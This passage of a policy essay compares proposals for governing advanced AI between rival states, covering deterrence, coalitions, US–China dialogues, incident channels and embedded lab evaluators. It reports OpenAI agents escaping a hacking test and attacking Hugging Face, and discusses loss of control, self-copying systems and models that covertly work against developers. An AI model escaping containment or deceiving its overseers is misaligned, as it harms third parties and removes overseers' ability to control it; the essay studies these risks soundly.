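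Hendrycks later answered critics in an essay with Adam Khoja, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The essay mainly argues that no superpower will do nothing while a rival turns a lead in AI into a threat to its survival, so governments will threaten sabotage anyway and can only choose whether to do it in an orderly way. Supporters writing in 2026 added that vague thresholds have served nuclear powers well, because a leader who has not promised an automatic response can still choose a moderate one.

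It is far from certain that a superpower would act. States have attacked weapons programs before they produced any weapons. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Hendrycks and colleagues' own examples are less encouraging. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's nuclear program. The United States carried out neither attack, because it judged that attacking would be worse than letting the two countries build nuclear weapons.

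Those cases suggest that a government might tolerate a rival's AI project for too long, while uncertainty about thresholds might lead it to attack too soon. The same government could make both errors at different times. Clear thresholds and open data centres would make both less likely, but rivals would have to agree on them, and MAIM is supposed to work between rivals who agree on very little.

### Democracies that keep a lead

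Dario Amodei of Anthropic described another approach, which he called an entente, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, expand its AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually even its adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than competing.

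In the same year Cullen O'Keefe, an American legal scholar, proposed Chips for Peace. Members would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and use export controls and similar tools to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

The entente would protect its members by staying ahead of rivals before anyone attacked. It resembles collective defence in that a group of friendly states faces known outsiders, but it lacks NATO's reliance on a promise to respond to an attack. In this respect it is closer to the ten-to-six naval ratio between the world wars. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival would try to sabotage this kind of bid to stay ahead.

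Chips for Peace comes closer to collective security because its members would accept rules on their own companies. Yet its main penalty falls on non-members, and a member that broke the rules would be harder to punish, especially if it was the United States. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, some authors consider traditional arms control ill-suited to AI that matches human abilities and suggest an "AI cartel" instead. A cartel of suppliers would also have difficulty punishing its largest member.

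To be open to all, either coalition would need entry terms that China could meet without changing its form of government. The terms would have to limit the founders' AI as well, and a founder that broke them would have to lose its chips just as an outsider would. New members would also need a say in changing the rules. Otherwise the coalition would be as unequal as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and countries might refuse to join, as India refused to join the treaty.

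Amodei wanted the coalition partly to promote democracy, which it could not easily do if it admitted China on equal terms. It would also give up the lead that was supposed to attract members. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under their own treaty, because they think racing is worse.

A lead may not last long enough to build such a coalition. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Amodei himself was calling for development to slow down by September 2026.

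### Pressing a rival to cooperate

*Coercive Cooperation*, an essay on AI strategy, proposes pressuring a rival into an arrangement that would benefit both sides. It assumes that advanced AI will make it possible to design and build enormous numbers of defensive weapons and to verify that they are defensive, so that both sides could be safe. A government might refuse because its officials do not believe this, its armed forces are organised to win, or it fears a trick. Pressure would help it overcome these obstacles.

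The essay draws on Thomas Schelling's distinction between a threat and a warning. A state that says it will defend itself if invaded is giving a warning, which is believable because it would defend itself anyway. Saying it will start a nuclear war to protect an ally is a threat, which people may doubt because carrying it out would do the state so much harm. The essay favors warnings, such as pointing out that an uncontrolled race may destroy both countries.

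In the essay's example, each side gains 95 if both cooperate. If only one seeks dominance, it gains 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek dominance, each faces something like a gamble between those extremes. The essay concludes that well-informed states that trusted each other would cooperate, but this does not quite follow from its numbers. If the gamble is even, it is worth zero on average. Seeking dominance is then always better, by 100 to 95 if the rival cooperates and by 0 to −100 if it does not, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

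Pressure can change that. A penalty of 10 for seeking dominance alone reduces the gain to 90, so a state does better to cooperate with a rival that also cooperates. But it still has to be about 95 per cent sure that the rival will cooperate, because it loses 100 if the rival seeks dominance. If early warning reduced that loss to 20, it would need to be only 80 per cent sure. The penalty is necessary in this example, but cooperation then depends mostly on inspection, which can make the state surer of its rival and give it early warning.

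In 2026 an advocate of this approach adapted it for France, Britain and the European Union. All three would announce that certain developments threatened their security, such as AI doing a substantial share of AI research outside any cooperative framework. If a state went ahead, they would respond with market restrictions, then cyberattacks and sabotage, and only as a last resort with conventional missile strikes on data centres. They would give this warning to allies as well as adversaries. They would also invite everyone to join an international body that held most of the world's advanced chips. Perhaps 30 per cent of its members would be enough to vote to switch off a dangerous project. The advocate is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

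Both versions have a goal close to that of cooperative security, since everyone would accept limits and openness. Their means are close to deterrence, but deterrence only requires a rival to refrain from something, while these proposals require it to join an institution and open its data centres. Schelling thought it much harder to make a state act than to make it hold back. Unlike doing nothing, signing under pressure shows that a state has given in.

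Declaring thresholds in advance gives other governments time to object, bargain or change course, and makes a later response look less like aggression. But developers already use AI to help build the next AI, so AI's part in that work may reach "a substantial share" gradually, with no clear day on which to act. If Europe let its threshold pass without acting, its next warning would be less credible. A vague threshold avoids this problem but lets a rival assume it has not crossed the threshold.

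A European threat of force against the United States, an ally, is the hardest to believe. The United States forced Britain and France to retreat from Suez in 1956, and European governments still depend on American weapons and intelligence. Europe could credibly threaten to restrict American AI companies because its market is large, but a threat to fire missiles at a data centre in Texas would not be credible, and the United States would have no reason to treat missiles aimed there as a warning rather than a threat.

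### Could a coalition outweigh the United States or China?

Collective security needs a coalition that is clearly stronger than any violator, so the distribution of AI computing power matters. In a 2025 study of AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues put about 75 per cent of the computing power they tracked in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. On these figures, the United States had about five times as much as China. The data covered machines up to March 2025 and perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, so the shares are rough and have probably changed.

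| State that breaks the limit | Its share | Who responds | Their combined share | Responders' power for each unit of the violator's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75 | Everyone else | 25 | 0.3 |
| China | 15 | Everyone else | 85 | 5.7 |
| China | 15 | Everyone except the United States | 10 | 0.7 |
| Any other state | At most 10 | The United States and China | 90 | At least 9 |

No coalition has more AI computing power than the United States, and none has more than China without American help. Even if the true American share were 55 per cent, the rest of the world together would have less. The Kupchans' condition for collective security therefore fails for AI computing power. It holds only for the states that Scher and colleagues would put under American and Chinese supervision.

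Defenders can reply that a country does not need more chips than its rival to sabotage the rival's data centre. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of chips that escape monitoring, not their share of the world's total. On their assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours, although building superintelligence would presumably take far more computation. Against a violator that fast, early detection and the ability to shut the site down help much more than having the most chips.

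Sabotage and bombing favour strong states. The United States could probably disable a small country's data centres without much risk. No state or existing coalition could bomb American or Chinese data centres without risking war with a nuclear power.

Control over chip supply is a better answer. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Two or three companies, the largest of them South Korean, dominate the market for the special memory the chips need. A few governments could therefore stop almost any country from adding to its stock of AI chips. Chips also last only a few years, so a violator's existing stock would slowly shrink under an embargo.

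Suppose chips wear out evenly over four years and factories only replace the ones that fail. If all new chips went to other countries, the American share would fall from 75 to 50 per cent in about 16 months, or sooner if production kept growing. This is a real penalty that requires no bombing. But 16 months is long compared with a training run, and a government that planned to break out would stockpile chips first. Scher and colleagues would let the Council cap yearly chip production for this reason.

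A chip embargo is losing force against China because China is building its own supply chain. It has hardly any force against the United States, because the governments that could impose it, those of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, all rely on American military protection. Washington used that dependence against Taiwan's and South Korea's nuclear plans in the 1970s, and it could do so again to protect its chip supply.

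## AI proposals that rely on rivals' shared vulnerability

Because no coalition can force the United States or China to give up an AI project, they will hold back only if their leaders believe that racing makes their own countries less safe. Palme made that argument about nuclear missiles, and several writers now make it about superintelligence.

The most careful version is Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). The title refers to the project that built the first atomic bomb. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China had recommended a similar project to develop AI that matches human abilities. Katzke and Futerman argue that if the premises needed to justify racing are true, racing defeats its own purpose. They do not try to settle how soon superintelligence will arrive or how hard it will be to control.

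### How a race could endanger the racer

A supporter of racing to build superintelligence has to assume that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. The gains would also have to come very quickly, because otherwise other states could keep up with projects of their own, or see the result coming and interfere. Governments would have to know all this and act rationally, mainly to survive rather than to expand. James Fearon doubts whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, which counts against the first assumption, but Katzke and Futerman grant that assumption for the sake of argument.

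If an American project came close to success, Chinese planners who accept these assumptions would expect to lose their nuclear deterrent for good. They could attack American data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping that Washington would not answer a limited attack with all-out war. They would have to do it before the system was finished. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

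They see three ways for the United States to avoid this. Its rivals might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no need to race them. It might keep its project secret, but the data centres would be enormous and use a great deal of electricity, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or its rivals might hold off because they still expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

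Espionage doesn't solve the problem either. A rival that can steal the results has less reason to attack, but the United States loses the lead it was racing for. Better security protects that lead but makes an attack more tempting.

The historical evidence for this step is mixed. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945, and the Soviet Union responded by spying and building its own bomb, though it could hardly have attacked the American program. The United States could have attacked the Soviet and Chinese programs but chose not to. States that fall behind have usually tried to catch up. But the Soviet Union could still catch up after the Americans had the bomb, whereas a government that believes AI will give the leader a decisive advantage expects no such chance.

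Even if no attack came, the United States could still lose control of the system. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely that is, but they argue that it is more likely and more harmful if the racer's own assumptions are right. A system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. The rapid progress that produces a decisive lead also leaves little time to develop methods of control, and those methods may stop working as the system becomes far more capable. Competition makes this worse by drawing people and computing power away from safety research.

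Even if the United States controlled the system, the people who ran it might also threaten the country. A company, project leader or security agency in charge of it would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the army that the United States had over its rivals. A race to protect democracy from dictatorship might therefore end democracy in the United States.

This last danger is the weakest reason for restraint, because the people who decide whether to race may expect to be in charge afterwards. It also matters less to China's leaders, since one party already holds power there, although they might well worry about which official or general would end up running the system.

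### A problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman conclude that well-informed states would rather nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only if they expected others to. They call this a trust dilemma, which is another name for the Stag Hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table prints the last pair in the reverse of the usual order, but only this reading fits their explanation.)

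Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A state therefore does better by holding back if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. With these values, inspectors could miss many violations and the agreement would still hold. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough", in which case a treaty would not need the airstrikes on data centres that MIRI's draft allows.

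The answer depends heavily on the numbers, and an example in the same paper gives the opposite result. Suppose the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as disastrous. It therefore races, because that carries the lower risk. On these figures, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too.

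More generally, if a state in this example would certainly win the race, it should hold back only if it thinks its rival's restraint is more likely than its own victory without disaster. The dangers Katzke and Futerman describe matter because each one lowers the chance of such a victory. For illustration, the example could also include a 20 per cent chance that a rival attacks and a 20 per cent chance that the system destroys the country's form of government.

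| Dangers the government takes seriously | Its chance of winning without disaster | How sure it must be that its rival will hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 90% | More than 90% |
| Loss of control and attack | 72% | More than 72% |
| Loss of control, attack and loss of its political system | 58% | More than 58% |

This calculation is crude because it treats every disaster as equally bad and ignores the fact that a state which might lose the race has less reason to enter it. But it does show that the two sides disagree about how sure a government must be of its rival's restraint. Both thresholds, 11 per cent and 90 per cent, are compatible with a trust dilemma, and they call for very different treaties. A government that only has to be 11 per cent sure can rely on satellites and common sense, while one that has to be 90 per cent sure needs inspectors inside its rival's data centres.

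Katzke and Futerman expect checking compliance to be fairly easy. They accept that military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart, but think a superintelligence project would stand out from ordinary AI development by its size. They also point out that an economy can't yet depend on a system nobody has built. By Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning, both conditions favour arms control. It seems doubtful that a project would stand out, however, because the companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell AI products and develop both with the same kinds of chips and data centres. Katzke and Futerman concede that spotting a project would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computation.

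### Danger from the rival and danger from the machine

Arguments of this kind often merge two claims. The first is that rivals endanger each other. For example, an American AI project could frighten China into an attack that harms both countries, so Americans are safer if Chinese leaders feel safe. This is common security in Palme's sense. The second is that the AI system endangers both countries, whoever builds it and whatever the countries think of each other. That is a shared danger, like a pandemic, and it need not involve a security dilemma.

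Either danger can exist without the other. A superintelligence that obeyed the American government perfectly would still frighten China, and one that nobody could control would endanger Americans even if China did not exist. The two also reinforce each other, because a government that fears its rival is more likely to rush and lose control of its AI.

Shared danger and danger from a rival call for different remedies. Governments can respond to a shared danger by comparing safety tests and warning each other of accidents, and neither has to give up anything the other fears. If the danger is large enough, a government would stop its own project without any promise from its rival, because continuing would harm it whatever the rival did. Danger from a rival requires reassurance, so each side has to hold back whatever alarms the other most and let the other see that it has done so.

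*The Manhattan Trap* makes both claims. Its argument about attack is a common security argument, and its argument about loss of control concerns a shared danger that the rivalry makes worse. The danger it describes to American democracy fits neither claim, because it would come from inside the winning country. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) is a shorter adaptation of the same work, so it adds no independent support. It gives more detail on first steps, proposing a dialogue between American and Chinese officials and technical experts that might lead to an agency like the IAEA. It also calls for President Trump to "force China to the negotiating table" by opposing superintelligence projects at home and abroad, which would require him to restrain American companies as well as press China.

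*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay from about mid-2025, focuses mainly on rivals and argues that belief in a decisive advantage is dangerous whether or not the belief is true. On its account, nobody will know exactly when a company is about to reach the crucial level of capability, and this uncertainty could lead the American or Chinese government to consider attacking data centres. Taiwan is in particular danger because TSMC makes the chips that American companies use. If Beijing thought those companies were close to success, it might act against the island when it would otherwise have waited.

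The essay's remedies include American–Chinese talks about advanced AI and, as a confidence-building measure, looser controls on chips for running finished models. It also recommends that companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained system work, so that governments could see what rivals had achieved. Publication might calm Washington and Beijing, but it would also give the models to anyone who wanted to misuse them, including terrorists.

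In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which he directs, Thomas Greminger argues mainly that no responsible country wants a catastrophe. He calls this a "shared instinct for self-preservation". He also mentions that AI could raise the odds of military escalation. He supports a proposal for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, in which states would agree on definitions of the worst risks, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together, without having to accept a cap on development.

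Greminger's precedents include the ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation. The first three support him less than he suggests. For example, no government feared that a rival would use refrigerator chemicals to dominate it, so countries could phase them out without worrying much about which country finished last. Nuclear proliferation is closer to the AI case, but the strongest states mainly restrained others.

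None of these four texts uses the phrase "common security", though two make Palme's argument and a third adapts it for general readers. China's 2023 initiative on AI uses the phrase but does not argue that a country endangers itself by racing.

### The case for racing

Supporters of racing usually start from the same assumption as Katzke and Futerman. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom they quote, expects that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't." If he is right, the worst outcome is for a hostile government to build it first. An American who thinks this way can accept that racing is risky and still prefer it to relying on Beijing's promises. GCSP quotes Trump as saying in July 2026 that whoever wins the race "is probably going to win, period".

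Supporters also argue that a lead is good for safety. A country that is two years ahead can spend one of them making sure its system is under control, whereas a country that is level with its rival has no such margin. Amodei's 2024 plan for a coalition of democracies relied on such a lead. (In 2017, according to The Cairo Review, Amodei had warned that an American–Chinese race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".)

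Katzke and Futerman argue that a wide lead invites attack and a narrow one leaves no time for safety. Their argument is good if China would attack American data centres. A supporter of racing can reply that American nuclear weapons have deterred China for decades and would probably continue to, especially if China could not tell how close the Americans were to superintelligence. Neither side can prove its case, because no state has faced this choice.

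Bessent makes a more modest argument for staying ahead. He said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers were using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This argument needs no assumption about superintelligence or decisive advantage, so *The Manhattan Trap* does not refute it. The paper itself holds that the United States can keep a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. However, Chinese officials may not be able to tell whether Washington is racing to superintelligence or only keeping its general advantage.

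Others doubt the dangers themselves. In early December 2026, senior Chinese AI figures at a forum in Hong Kong rejected calls by Amodei and Altman to slow down, according to the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which cites the South China Morning Post. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said AI is something engineers build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He compared it with civil aviation, which has strict safety rules and still improves. He thought evidence and markets should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests.

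Anyone who shares Gong's view will put the risk of losing control very low. In the example above, a government that thinks it has a 99 per cent chance of winning without disaster has to be 99 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. Advocates of common security therefore have to persuade both governments that the danger is real, and each government also has to know that the other is persuaded. Palme had an easier task in 1982, because the superpowers had already tested hundreds of nuclear weapons and photographs of Hiroshima were widely known. There is no comparable evidence for superintelligence, which nobody has yet seen.

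The Chinese speakers were less dismissive than the newspaper's headline suggests. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount", but he would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which are the systems that worry Amodei and Altman. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University pointed out that such a rule is difficult because companies may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. So some influential people in both countries fear similar systems but disagree about whether that is a reason to slow the rest of AI development. The Chinese speakers advise their government but do not speak for it. Still, an American official who wanted to keep racing could easily quote Gao, just as a Chinese official could quote Trump.

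### Statements by scientists

American and Chinese scientists have found it easier to agree than their governments have. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included leading American researchers and several Chinese professors, among them Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University.

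The International Dialogues on AI Safety brings together Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, and Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Meeting in Beijing in March 2024, members proposed red lines for AI development, one of which was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In their statement, they recalled that scientists and governments had cooperated during the Cold War to avert a nuclear catastrophe. In Venice that September, the group asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies.

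In 2025 researchers from both countries also took part in the meeting that produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research. According to the Cairo Review, none of the leading Chinese AI companies attended, and the Chinese government's position remained unclear. In July 2026 Nobel laureates meeting at the Vatican issued a further appeal, the Rome Declaration.

These statements deal mostly with shared danger, which helps explain why people from both countries could sign them. A scientist can say that an uncontrolled system would threaten everyone without blaming either government for the race. Vance and Arbatov could sign the Palme report for a similar reason, but any influence it had on Moscow came only after several years and a change of leader.

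### What Washington and Beijing have done

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on the risks of AI, and officials from both governments met in Geneva the following May without issuing a joint statement. In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment.

Talks resumed under Trump as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the two sides had just held a first AI dialogue during their eighth round of economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, chaired it. Both are economic officials, so neither commands the forces that the other country might fear.

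The leaders then confirmed the arrangement during Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts. Washington called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised one in November. The texts were otherwise much the same, and both said the two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

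On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The second aim concerns danger between rivals. He added that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

The incident channel could serve both aims. If an American AI system escaped its makers and began attacking Chinese networks, the American government could promptly warn China, which would help China defend itself, and say that it had not ordered the attack. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon. But the recipient has to believe the warning, and a government that had ordered an attack could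 also call it an accident.

The channel is far less clearly defined than the 1971 agreement. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong urged the governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report. Without such rules, each side would decide for itself whether to admit an embarrassing failure.

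Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent's announcement that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions comes closest to common security, because each side has reason to fear a rival whose machines can start a war on their own. But Bessent described the agreement both as requiring humans to take part in any military decision made with AI and as requiring this only in major operations, which would leave a great deal to machines. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance. The 2024 commitment covered only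 nuclear weapons, but both governments had put it in writing.

It is unclear whether the promised second round of the AI dialogue took place. Around 21 November, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). On 3 December, the Free Press Journal reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

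The two armed forces have meanwhile continued older forms of reassurance. Their officers discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Later that month in Shanghai they reviewed the rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Unlike the AI dialogue, these talks have a set of written rules that both sides can compare with what happened.

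The competition has also continued. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) says the latest restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models. On 4 December Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, accused Washington of creating a "technological iron curtain". Beijing has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack or were trained on sensitive data. Neither government has publicly offered to limit the AI it builds.

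## AI proposals that rely on openness and inspection

A government that refuses to limit its AI may still agree to tell others about it. Most of what officials and companies did about AI risk in 2026 was of this kind. They set up a channel for reporting accidents, convened experts and let outside testers into laboratories. The 1990s program of cooperative security also relied on openness, but as a way to check limits that governments had agreed on. Most AI proposals of this type start with openness and leave the limits for later.

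### Warnings, notice and shared tests

Several Cold War confidence-building measures have AI counterparts. The closest to being in place is the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026, though neither has explained what would trigger its use. A clearer model is the nuclear accident treaty adopted five months after the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986. It requires a state to warn others promptly if an accident may spread radiation across a border, and to give its time, place and nature.

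Other countries can detect a nuclear accident from its radiation even if the government responsible keeps it secret. Swedish monitors picked up the fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow announced anything. An AI incident may leave no such trace, and the company responsible may not know about it. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company traced the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face had made it public. A hotline between governments would not have carried a warning any sooner, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

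Governments could also announce large training runs in advance. Since 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. The European Union already requires AI developers to notify its Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes, or is sure to pass, 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

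An international version of the notice might give the site, the starting date and the number of chips. A rival could compare it with satellite pictures, and if a site looked busy when no run had been announced, the rival would at least have reason to ask about it. But under the system of mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a rival could use the same notice to decide when and where to strike.

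Friendly governments test AI models together. In November 2024 ten governments, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Commission but not China, formed a network of public AI safety institutes that run joint tests. Rivals would find this harder, because a thorough test of whether a model can design a pathogen or break into a power grid produces information that an enemy would want. Each side could run an agreed test on its own models and exchange only the scores, but then it would have to trust the other's scores.

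In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller counts transparency among the inducements that make a rival content to leave a project alone. All of these measures could work that way between enemies because they don't require either side to change what it wants. That is why Washington and Beijing could agree on a hotline while the chip dispute continued.

### An agency, a panel and a dialogue

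In May 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. The agency they proposed would cover projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect them, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how companies used the results.

The IAEA works like an accountant. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and check that what came in equals what went out plus what is left. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. The agency can't punish anyone, but if its board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it reports the state to the Security Council.

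This model suits AI badly for two reasons. Eight kilograms of plutonium will always be enough for about one bomb, but the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls every year, so an AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold. The second reason is political. The IAEA inspects most thoroughly in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, open only the civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would inspect most thoroughly the countries least likely to build superintelligence.

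Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different kind of body in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It is modelled on civil aviation, where an international organisation audits governments, and the governments regulate the airlines. The AI organisation would certify that a country supervised its own companies properly, so inspectors would see less of any company's secrets. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could withhold chips from those countries, so the scheme adds trade penalties to openness.

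The United Nations has started with a far more modest approach. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel writes an annual summary of the evidence, but it may not prescribe policy or cover military AI. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

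The panel has no power to inspect data centres, and its scientific summaries don't bind states. It may still be useful to advocates of common security, who need leaders in both Washington and Beijing to believe that the danger is real. The panel includes American and Chinese scientists, so neither government can easily dismiss its findings as the other's propaganda. But it works from published research, and the companies keep much of the evidence about the most capable systems private.

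### "Pacing the Frontier"

Pressure for more openness also came from inside those companies. The employees' petition of July 2026 warned that companies close to automating AI research might lose the ability to understand or control the results. It added that countries, like companies, faced pressure not to slow down alone. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz called the petition the most important open letter in years and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. Axios reported that OpenAI had also helped with the wording. The petition is therefore evidence both of what employees feared and of what the companies were willing to accept.

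On 4 September the New York State Assembly (2026) posted a letter in which the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Eight days later Amodei (2026) set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face suggested to him that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months. He thought an extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the risk.

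His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Every leading company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

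Amodei called the first step the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside large banks. Earlier evaluators had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this was not enough. A model can do serious harm while the company is still training it or using it internally, and the danger depends partly on the company's own monitoring, which a tester who sees only the model can't judge. Apollo, which tests models for deception, hoped to get work as an embedded evaluator and so had an interest in the argument, but the Hugging Face attack supports it.

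On 15 October, Anthropic began hosting six employees of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. They received office space, company computers and access to internal tools broadly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI named four assessors a month later.

| Company | Evaluator | Size or length | Subject |
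|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models work covertly against their developers |
| OpenAI | METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks | Whether its internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
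| OpenAI | Goodfire | Embedded researchers | The internal workings of models during training |

METR can publish its findings about Anthropic without prior approval. Anthropic may redact certain kinds of information, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists, among other things the evaluators do not normally see, customer data, lawyers' confidential exchanges and the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

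OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it has the right to explain how these restrictions limit its conclusions.

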